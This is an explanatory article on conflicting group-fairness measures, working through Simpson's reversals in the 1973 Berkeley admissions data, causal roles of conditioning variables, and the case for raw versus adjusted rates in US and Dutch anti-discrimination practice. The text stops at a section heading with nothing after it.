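# When measures of group fairness contradict each other: Simpson's reversals and conditioning on mediating variables

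## How a comparison between groups can reverse

Measures of group fairness compare how often people of different sexes, races or other groups receive a favourable decision, such as a job offer, a university place or release on bail. Two such measures can contradict each other on the same records. For example, a university may admit a smaller share of women than of men even though each department admits women at the same rate as men or a higher one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, or a Simpson's reversal. People disagree about whether the pooled comparison or the split one measures unfair treatment. The answer depends on how the factor used to split the records (a department, a job, a neighbourhood) relates to group membership and to the decision.

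A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which unequal treatment is suspect. Decisions satisfy statistical parity, sometimes called demographic parity, when all groups defined by that attribute receive favourable decisions at the same rate, with nothing held constant. Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates across groups among people who share the same values of chosen factors, such as applicants to the same department. The chosen factors are called the conditioning set, and the people who share one value of a factor form a stratum. Decisions can satisfy either kind of parity without satisfying the other.

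US employment law uses a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means making a decision because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group without justification. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's guide to the federal agenda, explains that an employer may be liable for disparate impact. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also describe how employers can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is related to the job.

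The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, wants to rescind the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute on which both legal ideas rest. Former equal-employment officials argue that the statute's two provisions do not conflict, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary of their response.

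### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

The standard example of a reversal comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, its graduate school decided 12,763 applications to 101 departments. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 applications from men and 35% of the 4,321 from women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (*Science*, 1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell started from these totals, deliberately proceeding as a naive investigator would. By "bias" they meant an association between sex and decision too strong for chance to explain. By "discrimination" they meant a decision influenced by an applicant's sex when sex had no bearing on the qualifications for entry.

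The opening calculation assumed that men and women applying in a given discipline were equally qualified, and that any differences between the fields they chose did not affect admission. Under those assumptions, the campus should have admitted about 1,771 women. It admitted 1,494, which was 277 fewer, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was practically zero. The women's impact ratio was 0.78, which would fall just short of the four-fifths threshold, although that rule governs hiring, not admissions.

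The campus as a whole had admitted 277 fewer women than expected. Faculty in each department largely decide who gets in, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. They set aside 16 of the 101 departments because these had no women applicants or turned nobody away. Only four of the other 85 had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

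The assumption about fields of study did not hold. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. This difference would not have distorted the overall comparison if all departments had been equally hard to enter, but women tended to apply to the harder ones. The weighted correlation between a department's difficulty and its share of women applicants was 0.56 across the 85 departments, and 0.65 among the 17 largest, which received two-thirds of all applications. Bickel and colleagues compared this to a school of fish, all the same size, swimming at a net with two sizes of mesh. If all the females try the small mesh and all the males try the large one, only males get through, even though a fish's sex does not affect whether it fits through either mesh.

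They also invented a university with two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", each perfectly even-handed:

| Department | Men admitted / applied | Women admitted / applied | Rate for men | Rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 / 400 | 100 / 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Social warfare | 50 / 150 | 150 / 450 | 33% | 33% |
| Both | 250 / 550 | 250 / 650 | 45% | 38% |

Most of the men applied to the easy department and most of the women to the hard one. Pooling the two departments produces a gap of seven percentage points, or about 21 fewer women than expected, even though sex played no part in the decisions.

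### Six departments and a weighted mean

Textbooks usually teach the case using Berkeley's six largest departments, labeled A to F, which received a little over a third of the applications. The rates below come from the exact figures that Soetewey (2026) calculated in *Why the overall rate can flip*. The last two columns give the share of men's and of women's applications to the six that went to each department.

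| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% | 30.7% | 5.9% |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% | 12.1% | 32.3% |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
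| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% | 100% | 100% |

Some copies of the table, including DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, misprint the number of men in department A as 835. The correct figure is 825, which makes the column add up to 2,691.

In the pooled figures, men lead by 14 points, about 45% to 30%. Within departments, women have the higher rate in four of the six (A, B, D and F) and men in two (C and E). These data therefore do not meet the strictest definition of Simpson's paradox, which requires every stratum to point the same way. However, the overall comparison does reverse once it is adjusted for where people applied.

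A group's pooled rate is a weighted mean of its rates in the separate departments, and the weights are the group's own mix of applications. Written out for the six departments:

```
Men:    0.307×62.1 + 0.208×63.0 + 0.121×36.9
        + 0.155×33.1 + 0.071×27.7 + 0.139×5.9  ≈ 45%

Women:  0.059×82.4 + 0.014×68.0 + 0.323×34.1
        + 0.204×34.9 + 0.214×23.9 + 0.186×7.0  ≈ 30%
```

Departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants, received half of the men's applications and 7% of the women's. They contribute about 32 percentage points to the men's overall admission rate and fewer than 6 to the women's. Women were admitted at higher rates than men in both departments, but so few women applied there that this had little effect on their overall rate.

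Standardisation removes the difference in weights by calculating what each group's overall rate would have been if both groups had spread their applications across departments in the same way, with each group's admission rate in each department unchanged. The University of Pennsylvania's page on the case, *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, follows the statistics textbook of Freedman, Pisani and Purves and uses the combined applications of both sexes as the common mix: 933 to department A, 585 to B, 918 to C, 792 to D, 584 to E and 714 to F, or 4,526 in all.

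```
Men:    (0.62×933 + 0.63×585 + 0.37×918
         + 0.33×792 + 0.28×584 + 0.06×714) / 4,526  =  39%

Women:  (0.82×933 + 0.68×585 + 0.34×918
         + 0.35×792 + 0.24×584 + 0.07×714) / 4,526  =  43%
```

On the standardised rates, women's selection rate is four percentage points higher than men's. The group with the lower impact ratio therefore changes from women, at 0.68 on the pooled rates, to men, at 0.90 on the standardised rates.

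The combined mix is one choice among several, and the choice matters. Soetewey repeated the calculation with other weights:

| Common mix of applications | Men | Women | Women's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each group keeps its own) | 44.5% | 30.4% | −14.2 |
| The men's | 44.5% | 51.6% | +7.1 |
| The women's | 30.2% | 30.4% | +0.1 |
| Both sexes combined | 38.7% | 43.0% | +4.3 |
| Equal weight for each department | 38.1% | 41.7% | +3.6 |

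The row for the women's mix also splits the original gap into two parts. If men had kept their own admission rate in each department but applied to departments in the same proportions as women, their overall rate would have fallen from 44.5% to 30.2%, which is almost the same as the women's rate. By this calculation, the difference in where people applied accounts for the whole 14-point gap, and the difference in how departments treated men and women accounts for almost none of it.

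The evidence that women also had an advantage within departments is much weaker. Department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher, accounts for 4.2 points of their 4.3-point advantage under the combined mix. Soetewey found that without department A, the standardised rates are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women. The women's rate in department B is based on 25 applicants, 17 of whom were admitted. The six departments therefore provide much stronger evidence that the pooled gap reflects the pattern of applications than that admissions generally favoured women.

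### When a reversal can occur

A comparison between groups can reverse only if the groups are distributed differently over the strata and the strata differ in their rates of favourable decisions. If both groups had the same distribution, the pooled difference would be a mean of the differences within strata, weighted by that distribution, and could not have the opposite sign from all of them. If a group's rate of favourable decisions were the same in every stratum, its distribution would not affect its pooled rate. For a reversal, the group that does better within strata must be concentrated in the strata where both groups have low rates.

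For the comparison to reverse, the group with the higher admission rate in each department must also be concentrated strongly enough in the harder departments. Soetewey's simplest model has an easy department and a hard one. Group A's admission rates are 72% and 22%, and group B's are 70% and 20%, so A is two percentage points ahead in each. Applying to the hard department instead of the easy one lowers an applicant's probability of admission by 50 percentage points in either group. Group A therefore falls behind overall if the share of its members applying to the hard department exceeds group B's share by more than 2/50, or four percentage points. In a model of this kind, a smaller difference between the groups' choices is enough to reverse the comparison when the advantage within departments is smaller or the difference in difficulty between them is larger.

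A group's overall rate is a weighted mean of its rates in each stratum, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. If one group's lowest rate in any stratum is higher than the other group's highest, no mix of applications can reverse the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives this condition and its converse, that when the ranges overlap, some choice of stratum sizes will produce a reversal with the same rates. At Berkeley the ranges overlapped widely, since the men's rates ran from 6% to 63% and the women's from 7% to 82%.

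It is hard to say how often reversals happen in practice. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, which the encyclopedia cites, the probability of a full reversal in a randomly generated table was at most about 3%. But real applications, arrests and salaries do not arise at random, and an analyst can split the records in many ways. According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear how far the simulated figure applies to real data. In small samples, chance alone can also produce a reversal in the observed frequencies when the underlying probabilities contain none.

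### What the whole campus showed

To assess all of Berkeley's departments together, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by its admission rate for men and women combined, then added up the results. If a department admitted half of its applicants and 100 women applied, they expected 50 women to get in. The total was 1,433 women, compared with 1,771 from the naive calculation. The departments they could use actually admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected. If sex and admission are unrelated within departments, a deviation that large in either direction has a probability of about 0.003.

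They ran the same calculation for the four preceding years. The campus admitted 24 more women than expected in 1969, four fewer in 1970, 25 more in 1971 and seven more in 1972, all within the range of chance. Only the 1973 difference fell outside that range, and it favoured women. They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants.

A campus total can hide bias in individual departments, because a department that admits 50 women too few is cancelled out by one that admits 50 too many. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell therefore also examined departments separately, although among 85 departments some will look biased by chance. In 1973, the result in the department least favourable to women had a probability of 69 in 100,000 if admissions there were even-handed. The chance that at least one of 85 even-handed departments would look that bad is about 57 in 1,000,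 which they thought still low enough to warrant a closer look. Over the five years, two units out of 94 admitted notably fewer women than expected, one by 16 and the other by 40. Two others admitted fewer men than expected, by 50 between them. In one of the units short of women, the likely reason was a drive to recruit members of minority groups, most of whom turned out to be men. Where women did better than expected, committees mostly appeared to be making up for long-standing shortages of women in their fields.

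The conclusion depends on the assumption that the men and women applying to each department were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues adopted this assumption because testing it would have been extremely difficult in practice, and admission counts alone cannot test it, however they are grouped. If the women applying to a department were on average stronger than the men, equal admission rates would conceal unfavourable treatment of women. If they were weaker, equal rates would conceal favourable treatment.

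Bickel and colleagues traced women's choice of departments to causes before graduate school. Many fields required a long sequence of mathematics courses, and girls and boys did not arrive equally prepared. Departments that required more mathematics tended to be easier to enter. Across 83 programmes, the correlation between the share of applicants admitted and the number of mathematics or statistics units expected was 0.38. Bickel and colleagues suggested that the less mathematical departments drew both people who lacked the preparation to go elsewhere and people who wanted those subjects for their own sake. Students in the humanities and social sciences also took longer to finish, which left fewer places free each year. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and less well funded fields that often led to poorer jobs.

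They called this explanation apparent and did not claim to have established it, and their records of applications and decisions could not have tested it. They also warned that finding no bias in admissions is no reason to assume there is none elsewhere in education or in professional life. Conversely, they warned that federal agencies that looked only at the campus totals would have felt justified in withholding research money that supported Berkeley's graduate students, female as well as male.

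### From Pearson to Blyth

The effect was already known by then. The British statisticians Karl Pearson, in 1899, and Udny Yule, in 1903, pointed out that pooling groups can create associations. Yule's example had no association within the subgroups, but one appeared when they were combined. In 1934, the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel set a full reversal as an exercise for logic students.

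The reversal is named after Edward Simpson because of his short 1951 paper. His figures, as reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe 52 patients. Half of both the treated and untreated patients recovered. Yet among the men, 61% of the treated recovered against 57% of the untreated, and among the women, 44% against 40%. Simpson's more lasting observation was that the numbers alone cannot determine which comparison is sensible. That depends on the situation they describe, and in a different situation the pooled table may be the right one to use.

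Colin Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972, and Bickel and colleagues cited him for it three years later. Blyth offered the reversal as a counterexample to a decision principle from the statistician Leonard Savage. The principle holds that anyone who would prefer one act to another if some event happened, and also if it did not, should prefer that act without knowing whether the event happened. A gambler would bet on the treated patient in either of two hospitals, yet untreated patients may recover more often when the two hospitals are combined.

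The computer scientist Judea Pearl later answered that the principle holds for actions. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change how people divide among the subgroups. On his account, the reversal surprises people because they hear "treated patients recover more often" as "treatment makes patients recover". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues disagree. They point out that a reversal is just as startling with red and blue marbles poured from two bags into one box, where no causation is involved, and that only 12% of the students they surveyed realised that the proportions in the parts do not determine the order in the whole. Pearl's proviso about moving people between subgroups also distinguishes factors that an analyst should hold constant from factors that can mislead.

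### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A factor that splits the data can be a confounder, a mediator or a collider, depending on its causal relation to the groups and the outcome. A confounder influences the outcome and is associated with group membership, but is not an effect of it. Group membership influences a mediator, which in turn influences the outcome. A collider is a factor that two others both influence. Each arrow in the diagrams below represents a causal influence, and any of the diagrams may also have an arrow directly from group to outcome. The first diagram shows a common cause, the simplest kind of confounder.

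```
Confounder:   group  ←  stratum  →  outcome

Mediator:     group  →  stratum  →  outcome

Collider:     group  →  stratum  ←  outcome
```

Colliders are the least intuitive of the three. Suppose that talent for music and talent for chess are unrelated among children, and that a school admits only children who have at least one of them. Every pupil without musical talent must then be good at chess, so the two talents are negatively correlated within the school. Looking only at the pupils creates an association that does not exist among children in general.

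The counts from machismatics and social warfare fit all three diagrams, once the labels change.

The first example involves a confounder, the severity of an illness. A hospital treats 1,200 patients with two drugs. Doctors give the first drug to 400 mild cases and 150 severe ones, and the second to 200 mild cases and 450 severe ones. Half of the mild cases recover and a third of the severe ones, whichever drug they take. Pooled, the first drug has a recovery rate of 45% and the second 38%. If severity is the only thing that affects both the doctor's choice and the recovery, the drugs are equally good, and the pooled gap arises only because a larger share of the first drug's patients were mild cases. The drugs should therefore be compared separately for mild and severe cases.

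In the original table, department can be read as a mediator, because sex influences the choice of department and the department determines the chance of admission. On this reading, the pooled gap of seven points is real, since women end up with fewer places because of something that follows from their sex. The split table shows only that committees treated men and women in the same department alike.

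For the collider, suppose the 1,200 people all applied to a single programme, which later sent everyone a survey. The first row of the table now holds the 600 who replied, and the second row holds those who did not. The reply rates were 80% for admitted men, 67% for rejected men, 40% for admitted women and 25% for rejected women. It is plausible that men would reply more often than women, and admitted applicants more often than rejected ones. The programme admitted 45% of men and 38% of women, and since applicants did not choose between departments, the gap comes from the programme's own decisions. An analyst who split the applicants by whether they replied would find identical admission rates for men and women in both rows and would wrongly clear the programme.

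The fit is no accident of these particular counts. Write g for group, s for stratum and o for outcome. The rules of probability allow anyone to break up the joint distribution of the three in any order:

```
P(g, s, o)  =  P(s) × P(g | s) × P(o | g, s)     (confounder)
            =  P(g) × P(s | g) × P(o | g, s)     (mediator)
            =  P(g) × P(o | g) × P(s | g, o)     (collider)
```

Each line follows the arrows of one diagram, including the extra arrow from group to outcome. The three products are always equal, so any table that fits one diagram fits the other two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, statistics alone cannot distinguish confounders from mediators. More data of the same kind would not help, because an analyst has to know something about how the records were produced, such as whether doctors knew the severity before they chose the drug, or whether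 the survey went out after the decision.

Given a causal diagram, Pearl's back-door criterion gives a sufficient condition for reading an adjusted comparison as a causal effect. The conditioning set must contain no variable that the cause affects, and it must block every path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. When both conditions hold, the analyst calculates an adjusted rate for each value of the cause by weighting the outcome rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of the whole population and adding the results. This is the standardisation that gave 39% and 43% for the six Berkeley departments. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the conditions hold, so only the diagram can justify calling the result the effect of a treatment or of a person's sex.

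Omitted-variable bias comes from failing to hold a relevant factor constant, as when someone compares the two drugs without regard to severity. Included-variable bias is the opposite error of holding constant a factor through which the disparity under study arises. Germund Hesslow's example of contraceptive pills, which the encyclopedia discusses, shows how adjusting for a mediator can distort an answer. The pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Anyone who held pregnancy constant when comparing women on the pill with other women would count the harm, leave out the protection, and misjudge the pill's overall effect.

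### Why "confounder" needs care with race and sex

In medicine, a typical confounder influences who receives the treatment, as a patient's condition can determine which drug she gets. Race and sex have few such causes. An applicant's choice of department, for example, does not determine her sex. Most of what universities, employers and courts record about a person, such as qualifications, occupation, address or criminal record, comes about long after birth. If such a factor is causally connected with race or sex, it will often be an effect of group membership, which makes it a mediator.

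True confounders do exist in this setting, but they arise indirectly, through ancestry or through the way records are collected. A child's race and the wealth or region she is born into both depend on her parents, so region can be associated with race without being an effect of the child's own race. If a company recruits women mainly at universities and men mainly from rival firms, its male applicants will be older even though sex does not influence age. If age matters for hiring, it will then confound a comparison between the sexes.

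Everyday usage blurs the distinction between confounders and mediators. The University of Pennsylvania page says that the choice of major "confounded the effect due to sex" at Berkeley. But if upbringing and schooling steer women toward some fields, as Bickel and colleagues believed, then sex affects the choice of department, which makes department a mediator. The back-door criterion would then rule out holding department constant when estimating the total effect of sex on admission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty and replies that a charge of discrimination often concerns only the direct effect, the part of the total that does not pass through such choices.

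The reply depends on sex being a cause. A cause is usually understood as something that one could in principle change while leaving everything before it as it was, and it is far from clear what it would mean to change only an applicant's sex or race. The encyclopedia leaves that question open and notes that whether adjusting for confounders can always remove a reversal depends partly on what counts as a cause or a confounder.

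## The case for comparing raw rates

On one view, the unadjusted gap is the right first measure of how an institution treats two groups, and for some purposes the only one needed. At Berkeley, this would mean starting with the campus-wide rates of 44% and 35% and asking the university to explain the difference before anyone splits the applications by department. The view has support in computer science, where researchers have proved that equal rates rule out discrimination under certain assumptions, and in law, where US and Dutch authorities use raw rates to decide whether a practice needs a justification.

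### What people live with

A raw gap measures how much more of a benefit or burden one group ends up with than another. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relies on this idea in its framework for risk profiling, *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025). Risk profiling means choosing whom to check by general characteristics, without evidence against any individual. The framework counts a higher chance of being checked because of race or nationality as a disadvantage, even if the person never notices the check and receives no penalty. The whole group may suffer too, because checking its members more often uncovers more of their offences and makes the group look more prone to offending.

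Adjusted comparisons leave out part of this burden. An inspection burdens a family equally whether inspectors chose the family for its postcode or its name. However, the size of a burden does not show who caused it. In the invented university with departments of machismatics and social warfare, women had a lower overall admission rate even though both departments were even-handed.

### How controls can remove a gap

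Past unfair treatment may have shaped the factors that analysts usually hold constant, such as income, education and address. If so, comparing only people who match on these factors leaves out any unfairness that worked through them. The Dutch framework lists language skills, postcode, income and vocational education as proxies for race or nationality, meaning that they are known or likely to correlate with it. An agency must justify using any of them in a risk profile. Judging whether a particular factor reflects past injustice requires evidence about that factor.

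Suppose an agency checks everyone in one district and nobody in another. If 80% of a minority but 20% of the majority live in the first district, the agency checks 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority. Within each district the two groups are checked at the same rate, so an analyst who holds district constant finds no gap.

The same thing happens with any fixed rule that does not use group membership. Write x for all the information the rule uses and f(x) for the resulting decision, with 1 for selection and 0 for no selection:

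```
P(selected | x, group A)  =  f(x)  =  P(selected | x, group B)
```

An algorithm that does not take race or sex as an input gives people with the same x the same decision, whatever their group. Anyone who conditions on all of the algorithm's inputs will therefore always find perfect conditional parity, however uneven the overall results.

Adding controls does not remove every gap. If employers react to age itself, a gap remains between older and younger applicants who are alike in all other respects. Adding controls can also widen a gap or reverse it, as happened at Berkeley. But an analyst who can choose among many recorded factors has a good chance of finding some that shrink the gap. If the strata become fine enough, most will contain members of only one group and allow no comparison.

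Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report commissioned by the Dutch institute, gives an invented example of a gap that shrinks when applicants with similar experience are compared. An employer selects 60% of male applicants and 33% of female applicants. Among applicants with little experience, the rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, and among those with a lot of experience they are 80% for both. These figures imply that half of the men but only about 6% of the women had a lot of experience. Weerts considers the remaining ten-point gap among the less experienced applicants worth investigating. A defender of raw rates would also ask why so few of the women had a lot of experience, and whether the job requires it.

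### Ease of checking

Comparing raw rates requires little information. Carey and Wu (2022) note in their survey *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical measures of fairness are relatively simple to calculate and usually need no assumptions about how the data are distributed. To check statistical parity, an auditor does not need to know who deserved a favourable decision. Records often lack this information. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and all checked whether their systems selected too many or too few people from particular groups. They made little or no use of measures based on causal models or on the similarity of individuals.

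Raw rates are also harder to manipulate than adjusted ones because nobody has to choose a conditioning set, but someone must still choose whom to compare. An employer who discourages women from applying can have equal selection rates among those who do apply. Weerts points out that applicants are not always a suitable reference group, for example when their mix of men and women differs from the sector's. The number of applicants also matters. If only ten women apply, selecting one more raises their rate by ten percentage points, while with thousands of applications a gap of 0.1 points can be statistically significant but make no practical difference.

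A simple measure does not guarantee effective oversight. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits that report impact ratios for automated hiring tools. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, cites a 2024 finding that only 5% of 391 covered employers had posted audit reports. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. We cannot tell from these figures whether most of the tools treat groups similarly or whether employers with poor results published nothing.

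### The "we're all equal" assumption

Equal rates are a natural standard if groups do not differ in anything relevant to the decision. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) made this assumption precise and called it "we're all equal". The paper distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as diligence, from the available measurements, such as grades, and from the decisions. Nobody can observe the ideal qualities directly, so any claim about fairness needs an assumption about them.

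One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements accurately reflect the differences between people. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities. If the second is true, a large gap between groups in test scores must come mainly from the way the test measures those qualities. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African American candidates.

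They define discrimination as "group skew", which is how much a process distorts the distances between groups compared with how much it distorts the distances within them. Suppose that the groups' underlying qualities differ by at most ε and the decisions they receive by at most ε′. Friedler and colleagues then prove that

```
group skew  ≤  max(ε, ε′) / δ
```

Here δ is a lower limit on the distortion within groups. It comes from small random shifts added to the data to avoid dividing by zero. If both differences are small compared with δ, equal treatment of the groups guarantees little discrimination in this sense.

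The guarantee fails if the groups differ. Friedler and colleagues describe a case in which biased measurements exaggerate a real difference in ability between two groups. Equalising the decisions removes the effects of both the exaggeration and the real difference, so people in the more able group receive worse decisions than less able people in the other group.

The assumption can be read as a factual claim or as a moral rule. The factual claim is that the groups have similar abilities, which evidence could show to be false for a particular set of applicants. Under the moral reading, the groups may differ, but the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools, and decision-makers must disregard it. Friedler and colleagues connect this reading with John Roemer, who argues that the circumstances of people's birth should not count against them,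 although their own effort and choices may.

The moral reading depends on whether the decision is an appropriate place to make up for earlier disadvantages, so evidence of unequal grades does not refute it. A college that sees admissions as a way to equalise opportunities between social classes can treat equal admission rates as its goal. If it instead wants the highest achievers at the time of admission, it can do so only if it believes that the measured differences between groups are errors.

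Friedler and colleagues do not say which assumption is correct, but they want researchers to state the one they use. People who split the data often need to assume a version of "we're all equal" too, as Bickel and colleagues did for the applicants to each Berkeley department.

### The Dutch test for risk profiling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights bases an official test on raw rates. Under its framework, a risk profile affects a group disproportionately if members are more likely to be checked than they would be under random sampling. The comparison covers everyone who could have broken the rule in question. The framework treats the people an agency selects and those it doesn't as being in comparable situations, because nobody is under suspicion yet. The test therefore doesn't adjust for any differences among the people to whom the rule applies.

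In practice, analysts compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that this is the same as testing for statistical parity. Let N₁ and N₀ be the sizes of two groups and q₁ and q₀ the rates at which the agency selects them:

```
     q₁N₁             N₁
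-------------  =  ---------     exactly when     q₁ = q₀
 q₁N₁ + q₀N₀       N₁ + N₀
```

For example, suppose a group makes up 2,000 of 8,000 people, or a quarter. If the agency selects 30% of each group, 600 of the 2,400 people selected belong to that group, which is also a quarter. Comparing shares is useful when the records do not show who was turned down. Weerts gives the example of a journalist who can find out which students started a degree course but not who applied for it.

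Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre list an investigation of student grants among the uses of this test. DUO, which administers the grants, checked whether students who received money for living away from home did. According to Weerts, staff manually selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

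A disproportionate effect does not by itself make a profile unlawful. The framework bans race as an explicit criterion in risk profiles, but an agency can justify an indirect effect if the profile has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

The institute tests for discrimination with raw rates but accepts adjustment for some purposes. It argues that crime statistics can never justify ethnic profiling, partly because differences between ethnic groups often largely disappear after adjustment for socioeconomic and other factors. This is consistent with its use of raw rates, since how heavily checks fall on each group is a separate question from whether ethnicity is linked to offending.

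### Equal rates through poor choices

A decision-maker can satisfy statistical parity while choosing badly within one group, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out in *Fairness through awareness* (2012). Carey and Wu, drawing on Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describe someone who carefully selects qualified people from one group but picks at random from the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 30 of them qualified, and an employer hires 30 from each, so the selection rate is 30% in both. All 30 hires from the first group are qualified, but only about nine from the second are, so about 21 qualified people in that group lose their places to unqualified ones.

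The assumption that "we're all equal" is true in this example, so it does not answer the objection. Friedler and colleagues' theorem does not exclude such treatment either, because group skew concerns differences between groups. Poor choices within a group increase the within-group distortion, which is in the denominator of group skew, so they can even lower the measured skew.

Equal rates can have a similar effect even when the selection is careful, if a larger share of one group qualifies. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank with 6,000 experienced workers applying for mortgages, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. The bank shortlists 30% of each group. In both groups, the shortlist includes 70% of those who would repay on time, but it also includes 10% of the experienced workers who would not and 26% of the young workers who would not. As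 a result, 78% of the shortlisted experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 23% of the shortlisted young workers.

Bargh and colleagues prove that when the groups' true repayment rates differ, the bank can equalise both its selection and error rates only by choosing no better than at random. They recommend investigating whether true rates differ before relying on statistical parity. They also note that the Dutch framework does not explicitly mention error rates.

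### Equal rates in the training data

Developers of hiring software sometimes try to achieve parity by removing past records until both groups have the same success rate, then training a model on the rest. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on data from an experiment by Neumark, Burn and Button, who sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 US job openings in retail, office administration, cleaning and security. The résumés for each opening showed comparable skills and experience but different ages. Employers called back about 19% of applicants aged around 30 and 14% of those aged around 50 or 65, an impact ratio of 0.75.

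Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to imitate the employers. First, they randomly deleted older applicants without a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false-positive rates, meaning how often a model recommended applicants whom employers had not called back. By this measure, the random forest seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points.

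However, the employers' decisions were biased. The researchers estimated how much being young had helped each applicant, then corrected the decisions that age was most likely to have influenced. They withdrew callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the rates were equal. Judged against the corrected decisions, the same random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points and the neural network by 9.5.

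Deleting records had equalised the callback rates, but in the remaining records employers had still called back less qualified younger applicants over better qualified older ones, and the models learned this pattern. When Sariola and colleagues also trained the random forest on corrected decisions, its gap fell to 1.7 points.

This is evidence against rebalancing data as a remedy, though the corrected decisions are estimates and the models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance. It is weaker evidence against raw rates as a measure, because the researchers equalised rates in the training data rather than in the models' recommendations, and the gaps they found are in false positives. The raw gap was the right measure in the original experiment because the experimenters had made the age groups equally qualified. The "we're all equal" assumption was therefore true by design, and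 the five-point gap in callbacks reflected the effect of age.

### A gap as a reason to investigate

Defenders of raw rates can accept these objections if they use the gap to decide where to investigate and do not treat equal rates as proof of fairness. Under both the Dutch framework and US disparate-impact law, a disproportionate effect leads to an examination of the reasons for it. Weerts writes that quantitative measures can never replace a court's assessment of discrimination. Starting with the raw gap requires the institution to justify any adjustment by explaining why experience or postcode is a legitimate reason for the difference. An analyst who holds these factors constant from the start has already accepted them as legitimate.

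Measuring a gap is also safer than automatically enforcing equality. In the hiring simulations in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), imposing statistical parity reduced the share of women hired because women were already shortlisted at a higher rate than men. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard correction to models in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education. The correction helped in nine of the 14 cases where the original gap exceeded 20 percentage points, but made things worse in three of the four where the gap was below five. Two of those three concerned loans to different types of business, so they are limited evidence about harm to people. Narla recommends measuring the gap before deciding whether to intervene.

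An investigation that begins only when raw rates differ will miss unequal treatment that leaves those rates equal. At the Barcelona agency, women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, but women were less likely than men to be shortlisted for full-time jobs.

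## The case for comparing people within legitimate categories

Another view is that groups need equal rates only among people who are alike in legitimate factors, those that may properly affect the decision. For pay, one could compare men and women who work the same hours. Any gap that remains among people who are alike in these factors counts as unfair, and the rest of the overall gap counts as explained. Anyone who accepts the choice of department as an explanation for Berkeley's campus-wide gap is applying this view.

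Supporters of comparing people within legitimate categories argue that equalising raw rates can itself be unfair. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders give an example in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011) from the Adult dataset, a standard collection of income records in which women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. If a model assigned both groups the same average income, men would receive less than women for the same hours, which they call reverse discrimination. But hours probably explain only a small part of the gap in these records, since men worked 16% longer and earned nearly three times as much, $30,400 a year against $10,900.

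### Explainable discrimination

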